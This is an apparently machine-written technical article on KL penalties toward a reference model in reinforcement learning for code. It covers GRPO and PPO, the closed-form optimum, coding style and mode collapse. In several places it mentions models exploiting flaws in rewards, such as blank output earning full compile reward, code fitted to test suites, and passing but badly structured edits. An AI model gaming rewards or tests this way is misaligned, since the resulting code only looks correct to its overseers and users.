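# KL regularization toward the reference model in reinforcement learning for code

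## Test rewards, reference models and coding style

KL regularization keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. The model being trained is the policy, and a second copy of it, usually frozen, is the reference model. The training program measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. The subtracted term is the KL penalty.

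The KL penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model scores the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Unit tests can score a program instead, by calling it with known inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A test reward covers only what the program does, so it doesn't penalize unreadable names or tangled structure. This suggests also using the KL penalty to keep the code looking like code that people write.

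### How a code model is made

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training stages of an 80-billion-parameter model built for coding agents. The team started with a general model pretrained to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) of existing text. They continued this training on trillions of tokens, most of them natural data. This data consisted of GitHub code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens at the level of whole repositories, and pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for review. An older Qwen model generated a smaller, synthetic share.

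The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Qwen's examples came from in-house data, agents' action sequences that worked when executed, and questions about documentation. A judging model also ranked candidate answers on a checklist that included conversational style.

The team began reinforcement learning only after that. It trained one copy of the model on single programming tasks, with unit tests as the reward. Models also wrote those tests, and the team kept the ones on which independently generated solutions agreed most. The team specialized other copies in web development, tool use and repository work, then distilled all the copies back into the SFT model. Recipes that use a KL penalty usually take the model after SFT and before reinforcement learning as their reference, so the reference has been trained on a lot of human code and some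 machine-written code.

### One reinforcement learning step

*CodeRL* (2022) framed program writing as a reinforcement learning problem in which the language model is the policy, each token is an action, and unit test results are the training signal. The loop has since become simpler, as in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

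Each step begins with 64 programming problems. For every problem the policy writes 16 complete answers, called rollouts, which makes 1,024 programs. The training system runs each program on the problem's tests and gives it a reward of 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. It then compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem. The result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

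Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that 4 of the 16 programs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing programs and lowers it for those in the failing ones. If all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

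GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) differs from the older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) in taking its baseline from a group of rollouts rather than estimating it with a second network, the value model. Li and colleagues ran their loop for 768 updates without a KL penalty.

This procedure assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so stylistic choices such as variable names and comments get the same advantage as the line that solved the problem.

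### What the tests leave open

Coding style here means the properties of a program that can vary without changing its test results, such as naming, comments, layout, the division into functions and the size of an edit. Human norms are the distribution of coding style in the code that people write for a given kind of task. Because people's styles differ, a model that wrote every program in the most common style would depart from human norms.

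*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its training data with a task that asks for the n-th Fibonacci number and has three tests: `fib(0) == 0`, `fib(8) == 21` and `fib(12) == 144`. Both programs below pass all three.

```python
def fib(n):
    """Return the n-th Fibonacci number."""
    previous, current = 0, 1
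    for _ in range(n):
        previous, current = current, previous + current
    return previous
```

```python
def fib(n):
    a=0;b=1;l=[]
    while len(l)<=n:
        l.append(a);c=a+b;a=b;b=c
    x=l[len(l)-1]
    if x==x: return x
    else: return 0
```

Most reviewers would send the second program back because it puts several statements on one line, stores a list it does not need, and ends in a branch that can never run. Both programs get a test reward of 1, so they would have equal advantages within one group of rollouts. The dead branch cannot affect the reward. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about any code that no test executes, and gives an example in which one test input ran only 75% of a correct solution.

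The same thing happens in larger work. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for maintainable edits, includes a task in which an agent extends a small `add` function to more numeric types over three steps. Some agents pasted in a separate definition for every type. Their code passed all the unit tests and failed only the benchmark's additional check on structure.

Programs that pass the same tests can still differ in quality. In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,695 Python tasks and examined the tasks that at least two models solved. The best and worst passing programs for a task differed by an average of 2.83 points on a 10-point score for code smells (surface signs of poor design) and 8.49 points on a 100-point maintainability index. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) reports no statistically significant correlation (0.075) between correctness and a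 composite quality score across 340 C# programs.

A test reward does not distinguish between passing programs by style, but it can still influence style because it reinforces any habit that tends to accompany passing. Li and colleagues found that rewarding the share of tests passed can strengthen brute-force heuristics and solutions fitted to the particular test suite.

### Measuring style

The measures that are easiest to compute come from linters, tools that scan source code for rule violations. *CodeAssay* (2026) counts the violations that the linter Flake8 finds per 100 logical lines, with and without the rules that concern only whitespace. It counts them only in programs that pass their tests and compares models only on tasks that all of them solved, since otherwise a model that solves only easy problems would appear to write cleaner code. Wakamatsu and colleagues use a similar smell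 score, which starts at 10 and falls with the number of messages per statement from the linter Pylint, with errors weighted five times as heavily as other messages.

Other metrics measure the structure of code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For simple functions, this is one more than the number of branching points. The first Fibonacci program above scores 2 and the second scores 3. The maintainability index combines this count with the program's length and the size of its vocabulary.

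None of these directly measures human norms. People often break linter rules, and a program with no violations may still look unlike anything a person would write. Edit distance is a more direct measure in some settings. In program repair, the number of characters changed from the original shows whether the model made a small correction or rewrote everything. When the model finishes a human's function, the distance between its completion and the human's shows how much a developer would have to change.

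Human judgment remains the standard, but it is expensive, and the substitutes are weak so far. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in one benchmark, readability scores from language models correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, and that an older static model did slightly better on Java, at 0.31. A last option is to measure how probable a program is under a model of human code. This captures unwritten conventions, but only as well as the model has learned them. Of these measures, it is the most closely related to the KL penalty.

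### KL divergence, and the hypothesis

KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over the same outputs. For each output sampled from the policy, we divide the policy's probability of that output by the reference model's and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over many outputs, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise.

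Suppose that, asked for Fibonacci numbers, the reference model writes the tidy program above nine times in ten and the cramped one the tenth time. After some training, the policy writes each half of the time. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

The KL coefficient, β, sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per nat of divergence from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the policy loses about 0.05 of reward for its drift. A policy that always wrote the cramped version would be 2.30 nats away and lose 0.23. Both programs pass and earn a test reward of 1, so only the penalty distinguishes between them.

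The KL penalty favors the reference model's own mixture, whatever that is. A policy that always wrote the tidy program would also be penalized, though its divergence would be only 0.11 nats. If the reference model had written the cramped version nine times in ten, the penalty would favor the cramped version instead.

The hypothesis is that KL regularization helps a policy keep a human coding style. The reference model has learned from an enormous amount of human code, so its probabilities reflect human conventions of naming, layout and structure, and a policy that stays close to it should keep them. This works only if the reference model has in fact learned those conventions and a policy can't change its style much with a KL divergence of only a few nats.

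### How the penalty entered code training

Some of the most informative early evidence comes from a study that did not use an ordinary KL penalty. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, trained a small model of 117 million parameters on short Python functions from GitHub. Only 56% of its samples compiled. When they rewarded only compilation, the rate rose quickly, but the model moved far from the original and most of its functions shrank to one line. They then tried rewarding each compilable program in proportion to its probability under the original model. This worked even less well, because the policy collapsed onto one short method, which it generated repeatedly. Rewarding likely code therefore differs from penalizing divergence, since divergence also rises when a policy puts all its probability on one output.

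Korbak and colleagues' method trains the policy to match the original model's distribution with non-compiling programs removed. It raised the compilation rate and only slightly reduced the programs' length and structural complexity. The programs also violated PEP 8, the Python style guide, slightly less often per character. This supports the idea that staying close to a model of human code preserves coding style. But Korbak and colleagues considered the usual KL penalty hard to balance against the reward and did not include it among their baselines.

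The penalty itself appears a year later in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system called CompCoder. Its reward was +1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that does not, so even a string of blanks earned +1. Wang and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting such flaws, and that the resulting code compiles but strays far from what the original training would make likely. They adopted a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned generator from earlier work on human preferences, to keep the policy in the range where the reward is valid.

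In a test on completing the last 25 tokens of Python functions, the full system raised the compilation rate from 46.84% to 94.48%, while similarity to the human original barely changed (64.47 before, 64.53 after). The system seems to have preserved style, but this can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because Wang and colleagues also retrained the generator on human code between rounds of reinforcement learning and counted blank output as a failure. They report no run without the penalty.

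In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained PPOCoder with PPO, which CompCoder had also used. They used the same graded test reward as CodeRL: +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. They added the KL penalty to control exploration and to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model had already learned. They preferred it to CodeRL's remedy of continuing to imitate example solutions, which they blamed for memorization. On Python completion, the compilation rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68% and edit similarity from 68.54 to 69.22. For code translation, Shojaee and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the policy from producing short, arbitrary programs that compile easily, but their reward also discouraged such programs by rewarding a match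 to the structure of a correct solution. When they compared runs with and without the penalty on Java-to-Python translation, the penalty clearly improved the compilation rate, but they did not measure style.

Gorinski and colleagues wanted to keep their model from over-fitting and moving too far from the original. They adjusted β automatically to keep the average divergence per token below a target, which was 0.07 in the main experiments. Without a limit, divergence was still modest and never exceeded 0.2. The limit barely changed the chance of solving a problem in one attempt (25.1% without it, 25.5% with it) but raised the chance of solving it within 100 attempts from 56.1% to 58.7%. A much tighter target of 0.02 raised the 100-attempt figure to 60.5% but cut the one-attempt figure to 22.5%. In these runs, limiting divergence mainly improved the variety of solutions.

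By 2024 the penalty was standard. *StepCoder*, by Dou and colleagues, includes it with the SFT model as reference and gives no stylistic reason for it. The closest to a stylistic reason in this period comes from work on review comments rather than code. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) uses the penalty to keep the comments, which are prose, coherent under a learned reward. *ExecuCritic* (2026) is a rare case where style is the stated purpose. It trains a code model on both test results and a learned critic's scores, and keeps a small KL term toward the SFT model so that the policy does not drift into "degenerate styles that the critic happens to overrate". Even here, the risk comes from the learned critic rather than the unit tests.

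## What the KL penalty asks a model to do

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the KL penalty in terms of style: the model at the start of training "has a style that you would like to stay close to". Whether the penalty preserves that style depends first on which policy earns the highest reward after the penalty is subtracted, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive that policy exactly.

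### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward of program $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The KL-regularized objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every possible program, which is far too many to enumerate. Training therefore relies on estimates from sampled programs, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain. The best policy still has a simple formula. Multiply each program's reference probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

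$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

To see that this is the optimum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $R(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Put this into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

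The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore fits the policy to $\pi^*$, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the reward.

The last equation also shows that any other policy falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The same identity appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026).

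### Programs with equal rewards keep their odds

When we compare two programs under the optimum, $Z$ drops out:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If both programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, the last term is zero, and their odds are the same as under the reference model for any β above zero. The same holds for groups of passing programs, since every program in them has its probability multiplied by the same factor.

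Suppose on some problem the reference model writes clean passing programs with probability 0.06, terse passing programs with probability 0.02, and failing programs with probability 0.92. At β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a program's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.39. The three weights become 0.443, 0.148 and 0.92, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table.

| | Clean, passing | Terse, passing | Failing |
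|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.098 | 0.609 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.7496 | 0.2499 | 0.0005 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Clean code stays three times as common as terse code in every row. Lowering β reduces the share of failing programs without changing this ratio. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference distribution restricted to programs that pass. Korbak and colleagues aimed for the same kind of distribution, but restricted to programs that compile.

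This is the best theoretical argument that the penalty preserves style, but it covers only the passing programs, whose style may differ from the reference model's style overall. Suppose that in the example, failing clean programs have probability 0.84 and failing terse ones 0.08. The reference model then writes clean code 90% of the time, but its terse programs pass more often (20% of them, against about 7% of the clean ones), so at small β the optimum is only 75% clean. Even perfect training shifts the policy toward the style in which the reference model succeeds more often, which on a hard problem could be brute force.

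The argument no longer applies when β is exactly zero. A policy that writes only clean passing programs, one that writes only terse passing programs, and any mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 1. The objective doesn't favor any of them, so the policy's style depends on where training starts and how the updates change it.

### Small differences in reward

The protection also weakens when the reward favors a style. Suppose the reference model writes three clean passing programs for every terse one, and a length penalty leaves the terse ones with 0.05 more reward. The optimum then multiplies the odds of terse code by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.65, and clean code is still more common, by about 1.8 to 1. At β = 0.01 the factor is 148, and about 98% of passing programs are terse. The two styles are equally common at β = 0.05/ln 3, or about 0.046. If β is small enough,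 a bonus too small to notice in a plot of average reward can therefore determine which style is more common.

Rewards that give partial credit for tests create such differences too. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems, where a slow program may pass the small tests and run out of time on the large ones. In one experiment they set six limits on test input size, the last of which admitted every test. A program earned a sixth of a point for each limit at which it passed every admitted test. A brute-force program that handled inputs of up to 10,000 characters but no larger would earn 0.5, and an efficient one would earn 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimum would multiply the odds of the efficient program over the brute-force one by $e^5$, again about 148.

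Zheng and colleagues used the closed-form optimum to explain why this partial credit did not help. Stricter tests had led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more with wrong answers, so the share of hard problems solved barely changed. Partial credit led to the same trade-off. The graded reward is the average of six pass-or-fail rewards. Because the reward appears in an exponent, the optimum for this average is the geometric mean of the six separate optima, rescaled to add up to one. On this view, partial credit recombines test results that the pass-or-fail rewards already used and adds no information about why a program failed.

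They offer this only as intuition, since their runs had no KL penalty and no reference model, but it helps explain how a penalty would affect style under graded test rewards. If two programs had identical test results, the odds between them would stay the same as in the reference model under each of the six optima, and so under the geometric mean. The odds between a short, simple, slow program and a longer, faster one would change, because they pass different tests.

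### How little a collapse costs

Under the pass-or-fail reward, the optimum at small β is three-quarters clean programs and one-quarter terse ones. If the policy collapses and writes only terse passing programs, its divergence from that optimum is ln(1/0.25) = ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The collapsed policy is 3.91 nats from the reference model and the optimum is 2.53 nats from it, a difference that is also ln 4.

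The lost score is β times 1.39. At β = 0.1 this is 0.14, as much as failing one extra program in seven, which would almost certainly affect training. At β = 0.001 it is 0.0014, or one extra failure in about 720 programs. In a batch of 1,024 programs of which half pass, as in Li and colleagues' batches, the pass rate has a standard error of about 0.016, about eleven times the penalty for losing the clean style altogether at β = 0.001.

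The hypothesis requires style to be hard to change within a few nats, but here 1.39 nats is enough to eliminate the majority style. Real programs involve many stylistic choices, and if the choices are independent, their contributions to the KL divergence add up. Suppose a program has ten, such as how to name variables, write comments and handle errors, and for each one the policy always picks an option that the reference model picks a quarter of the time. The total divergence is then 13.9 nats. Gorinski and colleagues' main target of 0.07 nats per token allows 14 nats over a program of 200 tokens. Some of that has to go toward making the program correct, but a limit of this size seems to leave room for large changes of style.

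The penalty is much more effective against code that the reference model would almost never write. A policy that always produced a program with a reference probability of one in a million would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model. The penalty would be 1.38 at β = 0.1, more than the whole reward for passing the tests, but only 0.014 at β = 0.001.

### Reverse and forward KL

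The penalty is cheap to override in this way partly because of the direction in which it measures divergence. Reverse KL, the usual choice, averages over programs that the policy writes. A program that the policy has stopped writing contributes nothing to the average, however common it was in the reference model. Forward KL averages over the reference model's programs instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

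Forward KL grows without limit if the policy's probability for any program that the reference model can produce falls toward zero. It therefore penalizes the policy for ceasing to write programs that are likely under the reference model, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing programs that are unlikely under the reference model. For coding style, reverse KL discourages strange-looking code but does little to keep the variety found in human code.

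GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty as well. It is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Two programs with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so with a pass-or-fail reward the forward penalty preserves the 3 to 1 ratio just as the reverse penalty does.

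The difference between reverse and forward KL is visible when terse code earns the extra 0.05. At β = 0.001, the reverse-KL optimum gives clean code a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²², so no training run would ever sample it. The forward-KL optimum keeps it at 0.12%, which is still a negligible share for the style that the reference model preferred. At β = 0.01, the forward optimum keeps slightly less clean code than the reverse one (1.2% against 2.0%).

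Forward KL also preserves unwanted habits. With the pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum still writes failing programs 9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for reverse KL. A comparison in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) fits this pattern, though it used mathematics rather than code. Reverse KL gave better results, and the suggested reason is that forward KL keeps the outputs too random. Even so, researchers now study the choice of direction itself, as in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

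Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) follows this view and attributes the loss of varied solutions to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description applies to distributions too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, which must either cover one peak or stretch over both. A language model can represent both peaks, so if training succeeds, the result depends on the shape of the target.

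### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) mainly claim that the target often has only one peak. When it does, correct optimization should produce mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one of several good answers. The claim rests on two properties of the closed-form optimum, and both appear in the example of clean and terse code.

Reward differences have an exponential effect on how likely the model is to give each answer. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. Their argument applies fully to the 0.05 bonus for terse code. If β is small and the reward varies with style, the model's code will become nearly uniform in style, and the KL penalty won't prevent it.

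*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does the optimum, and the policy cannot collapse onto a single output. This is true but guarantees very little, because a probability can be above zero and still negligible. At 6 × 10⁻²², the clean style has effectively disappeared.

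The other property is that programs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because a correct answer that is rare in the reference model stays rare, and lowering β doesn't help. *SAGE* (2026) similarly criticizes the penalty for confining exploration to what the reference model already supports. If the reference model wrote clean code a thousand times as often as terse code, the optimum would look collapsed. In the example, the odds are only 3 to 1, so the optimum still uses both styles regularly. With a pass-or-fail reward, the objective here preserves the reference model's existing imbalance rather than creating a collapse.

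Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone searching for new algorithms or drug molecules wants rare good answers to become more common. Someone who wants code to look human wants common conventions to remain common, which the penalty helps with by keeping the reference odds. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds just enough reward to good answers that are unlikely under the reference model to make all good answers equally probable. If clean and terse code were each a single program, MARA at β = 0.1 would add 0.11 to the reward of the terse one, and each would appear half of the time. This increases diversity, but it moves the policy away from the reference model's conventions.

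Their own language-model experiment also suggests a cause of collapse other than the objective. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally if the format was right. They repeated the training with different values of β and different random seeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer. Most ended on 1, which the original model preferred, so some must have ended on 2. Under their formula, answers with equal rewards should keep their original odds at every β, so the optimal policy would still prefer 1. The runs that ended on 2 therefore had not reached the optimum, and the explanation has to lie in how training moves the policy.

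### Why training may not reach the optimum

The closed-form optimum assumes that the policy can set the probability of each program separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every program, and it often can't predict which attempts will pass until it has written them. It can therefore learn to favor a style much more easily than it can learn to favor only the correct programs within that style.

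In one version of the example, the reference model writes clean code 90% of the time, with a pass rate of about 7%, and terse code 10% of the time, with a pass rate of 20%. Suppose a policy can change how often it uses each style but can't improve its pass rate within either. The average reward is 0.133 higher for terse code, so the best such policy multiplies the reference model's odds of terse code by $e^{0.133/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 it still writes clean code about 70% of the time. At β = 0.01 it writes almost nothing but terse code, although the unrestricted optimum at the same β is 75% clean. Real policies fall somewhere between this restricted policy and the unrestricted optimum, since training does improve correctness within a style. The less it can do so, the more a difference in pass rates acts like a direct reward for the more successful style.

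Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about what they call strategies, groups of rollouts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. They show that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β, the KL-regularized optimum puts almost all probability on the best strategy. In their experiments, GRPO eventually lost accuracy abruptly on a mathematics competition benchmark, with or without a KL penalty. The theorem requires a reward gap, so it does not apply to two styles that succeed equally often. They also did not measure coding style.

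Equal success doesn't guarantee stability either. Consider a very simple policy that stores one adjustable score per program and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\left[R(y) - \bar{R}\right]$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's current average reward. Clean and terse passing programs have the same reward, but clean ones start with three times the probability, so their score rises three times as fast. This increases their lead, which speeds up their growth further. If we treat each category in the original example as a single program and apply exact gradients with no penalty, the odds of clean to terse code grow from 3 to 1 to about 65 to 1 by the time 99% of programs pass.

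Nothing in the reward favored this change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and treats KL regularization as a counterforce that needs careful tuning. In the softmax example, once the odds have reached 65 to 1, a penalty with β = 0.001 favors terse code by only 0.003 of a reward unit. This pushes the model back toward the original odds, but so weakly that training may well stop before it restores them.

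With real rollouts, chance adds to the problem because the policy learns only from the programs it happens to sample. If it happens to sample many terse solutions, the rarer style can gain a lead that later updates enlarge. This may be how some runs in the number-picking experiment ended on 2. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual way of adding the penalty also gives a biased gradient, so even with unlimited samples it would not optimize exactly the objective described here.

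## How PPO and GRPO compute the penalty

PPO and GRPO both use the tokens the policy has just written to estimate how far it has drifted from the reference model. PPO subtracts this estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The two penalties have different gradients, so the same β can keep a policy closer to the reference model in one system than in another.

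### PPO: the penalty inside the reward

A language model writes a program one token at a time, so the log-ratio of a whole program is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. PPO, as used for language models, gives every token its own reward:

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and both models compute its probability given the prompt and all earlier tokens. $R_t$ is the test reward at the last token and zero at every other token.

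Suppose a passing program has four tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, 1.61, 0.1 and −0.3, and β is 0.1. The token rewards are −0.02, −0.161, −0.01 and 1.03. PPO sums the rewards from each token to the end of the program, giving returns of 0.839, 0.859, 1.02 and 1.03. A token's advantage is its return minus the value model's prediction of it. The first token's return includes the whole penalty of 0.161, although most of the drift happened at the second token. This is correct because the first token influenced the tokens after it.

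The policy then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the rollouts, and ε is often 0.2. In simplified form, following the code in Lambert's textbook, one batch looks like this:

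```
sample programs from the policy; save token log-probabilities as old_logp
ref_logp = log-probabilities of the same tokens under the reference
reward = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)        # one value per token
reward[last token] += test_reward
returns = sum of rewards from each token to the end
advantage = returns - value_model(tokens)
repeat for a few gradient steps:
    ratio = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
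    maximize mean(min(ratio * advantage,
                      clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * advantage))
    train value_model to predict returns
```

### GRPO: the penalty beside the advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems. With $A_i$ as the group-based advantage of rollout $i$, the policy maximizes the average over rollouts and tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, k_{3,i,t}$$

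where $k_3$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token, defined below.

```
sample 16 programs per problem; save old_logp and ref_logp
advantage = (test_reward - group_mean) / group_std   # same for all tokens
repeat for one or more gradient steps:
    ratio = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
    r = exp(ref_logp - new_logp)
    k3 = r - 1 - log(r)
    maximize mean(min(ratio * advantage,
                      clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * advantage) - beta * k3)
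```

*DeepSeekMath* explains that moving the penalty keeps the advantage simple to calculate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives a stronger reason. Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization, and training collapsed for all three models they tested on mathematics. They attribute the collapse to the penalty changing the group's mean and standard deviation. For example, when all 16 programs pass, their rewards differ only by β times their drift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The policy then gets full-strength advantages based only on closeness to the reference model, however small β is.

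GRPO's separate term avoids this. It also keeps pulling the policy toward the reference model when every advantage is zero because the programs all pass or all fail.

The disadvantage is that GRPO penalizes each token only for its own drift. In the four-token example, the penalty contributes 0.018 to the first token's update, compared with 0.161 in PPO before the value model's correction. Suppose a policy writes ordinary code until it opens a comment, then fills the comment with text that the reference model would never produce. GRPO's penalty discourages only the text inside the comment, while PPO's also discourages opening it.

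Yao and colleagues restore the missing part by adding the sum of later log-ratios to the penalty after computing the advantage. They measured the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the corrected penalty did best at 45.2%, compared with 22.0% for GRPO's usual penalty and 27.5% for no penalty. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did best at 50.9%, compared with 42.2% for the corrected penalty and 34.2% for no penalty.

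### Clipping and the penalty limit different distances

PPO and GRPO both compare the policy with two other models. Clipping uses $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the model that generated the current batch of rollouts. The KL penalty uses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model from before reinforcement learning.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated a rollout, and ε is 0.2. The objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.08 if it is negative. Clipping doesn't bring the probability back within these limits, and updates for other tokens can still move it further because all tokens share the model's parameters.

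Clipping slows a change of style but doesn't limit how far it can go, because each batch starts from the new policy. In the next batch, the upper limit rises from 0.12 to 0.144. At 20% per batch, a token's probability could rise from 1% to over 50% in 22 batches. Li and colleagues' loop on code ran for 768 updates.

Clipping has no effect in the first gradient step on a batch, because the policy is still identical to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and every ratio is 1. The main training run in *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, so of the two limits, only the KL penalty (β = 0.04) was in effect.

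The two distances are also easy to confuse when reading training logs. Lambert's example code for PPO logs an approximate KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which can stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy moves very far from the reference model.

The reference model may change as well. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant of GRPO that copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each round. The penalty then pulls the policy toward the style it had at the last copy, which may already differ from the original model's.

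### Three estimates of the same divergence

Training systems estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens with one of three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. With $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

For individual tokens they can give very different values:

| Policy's probability | Reference's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
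|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.1 |

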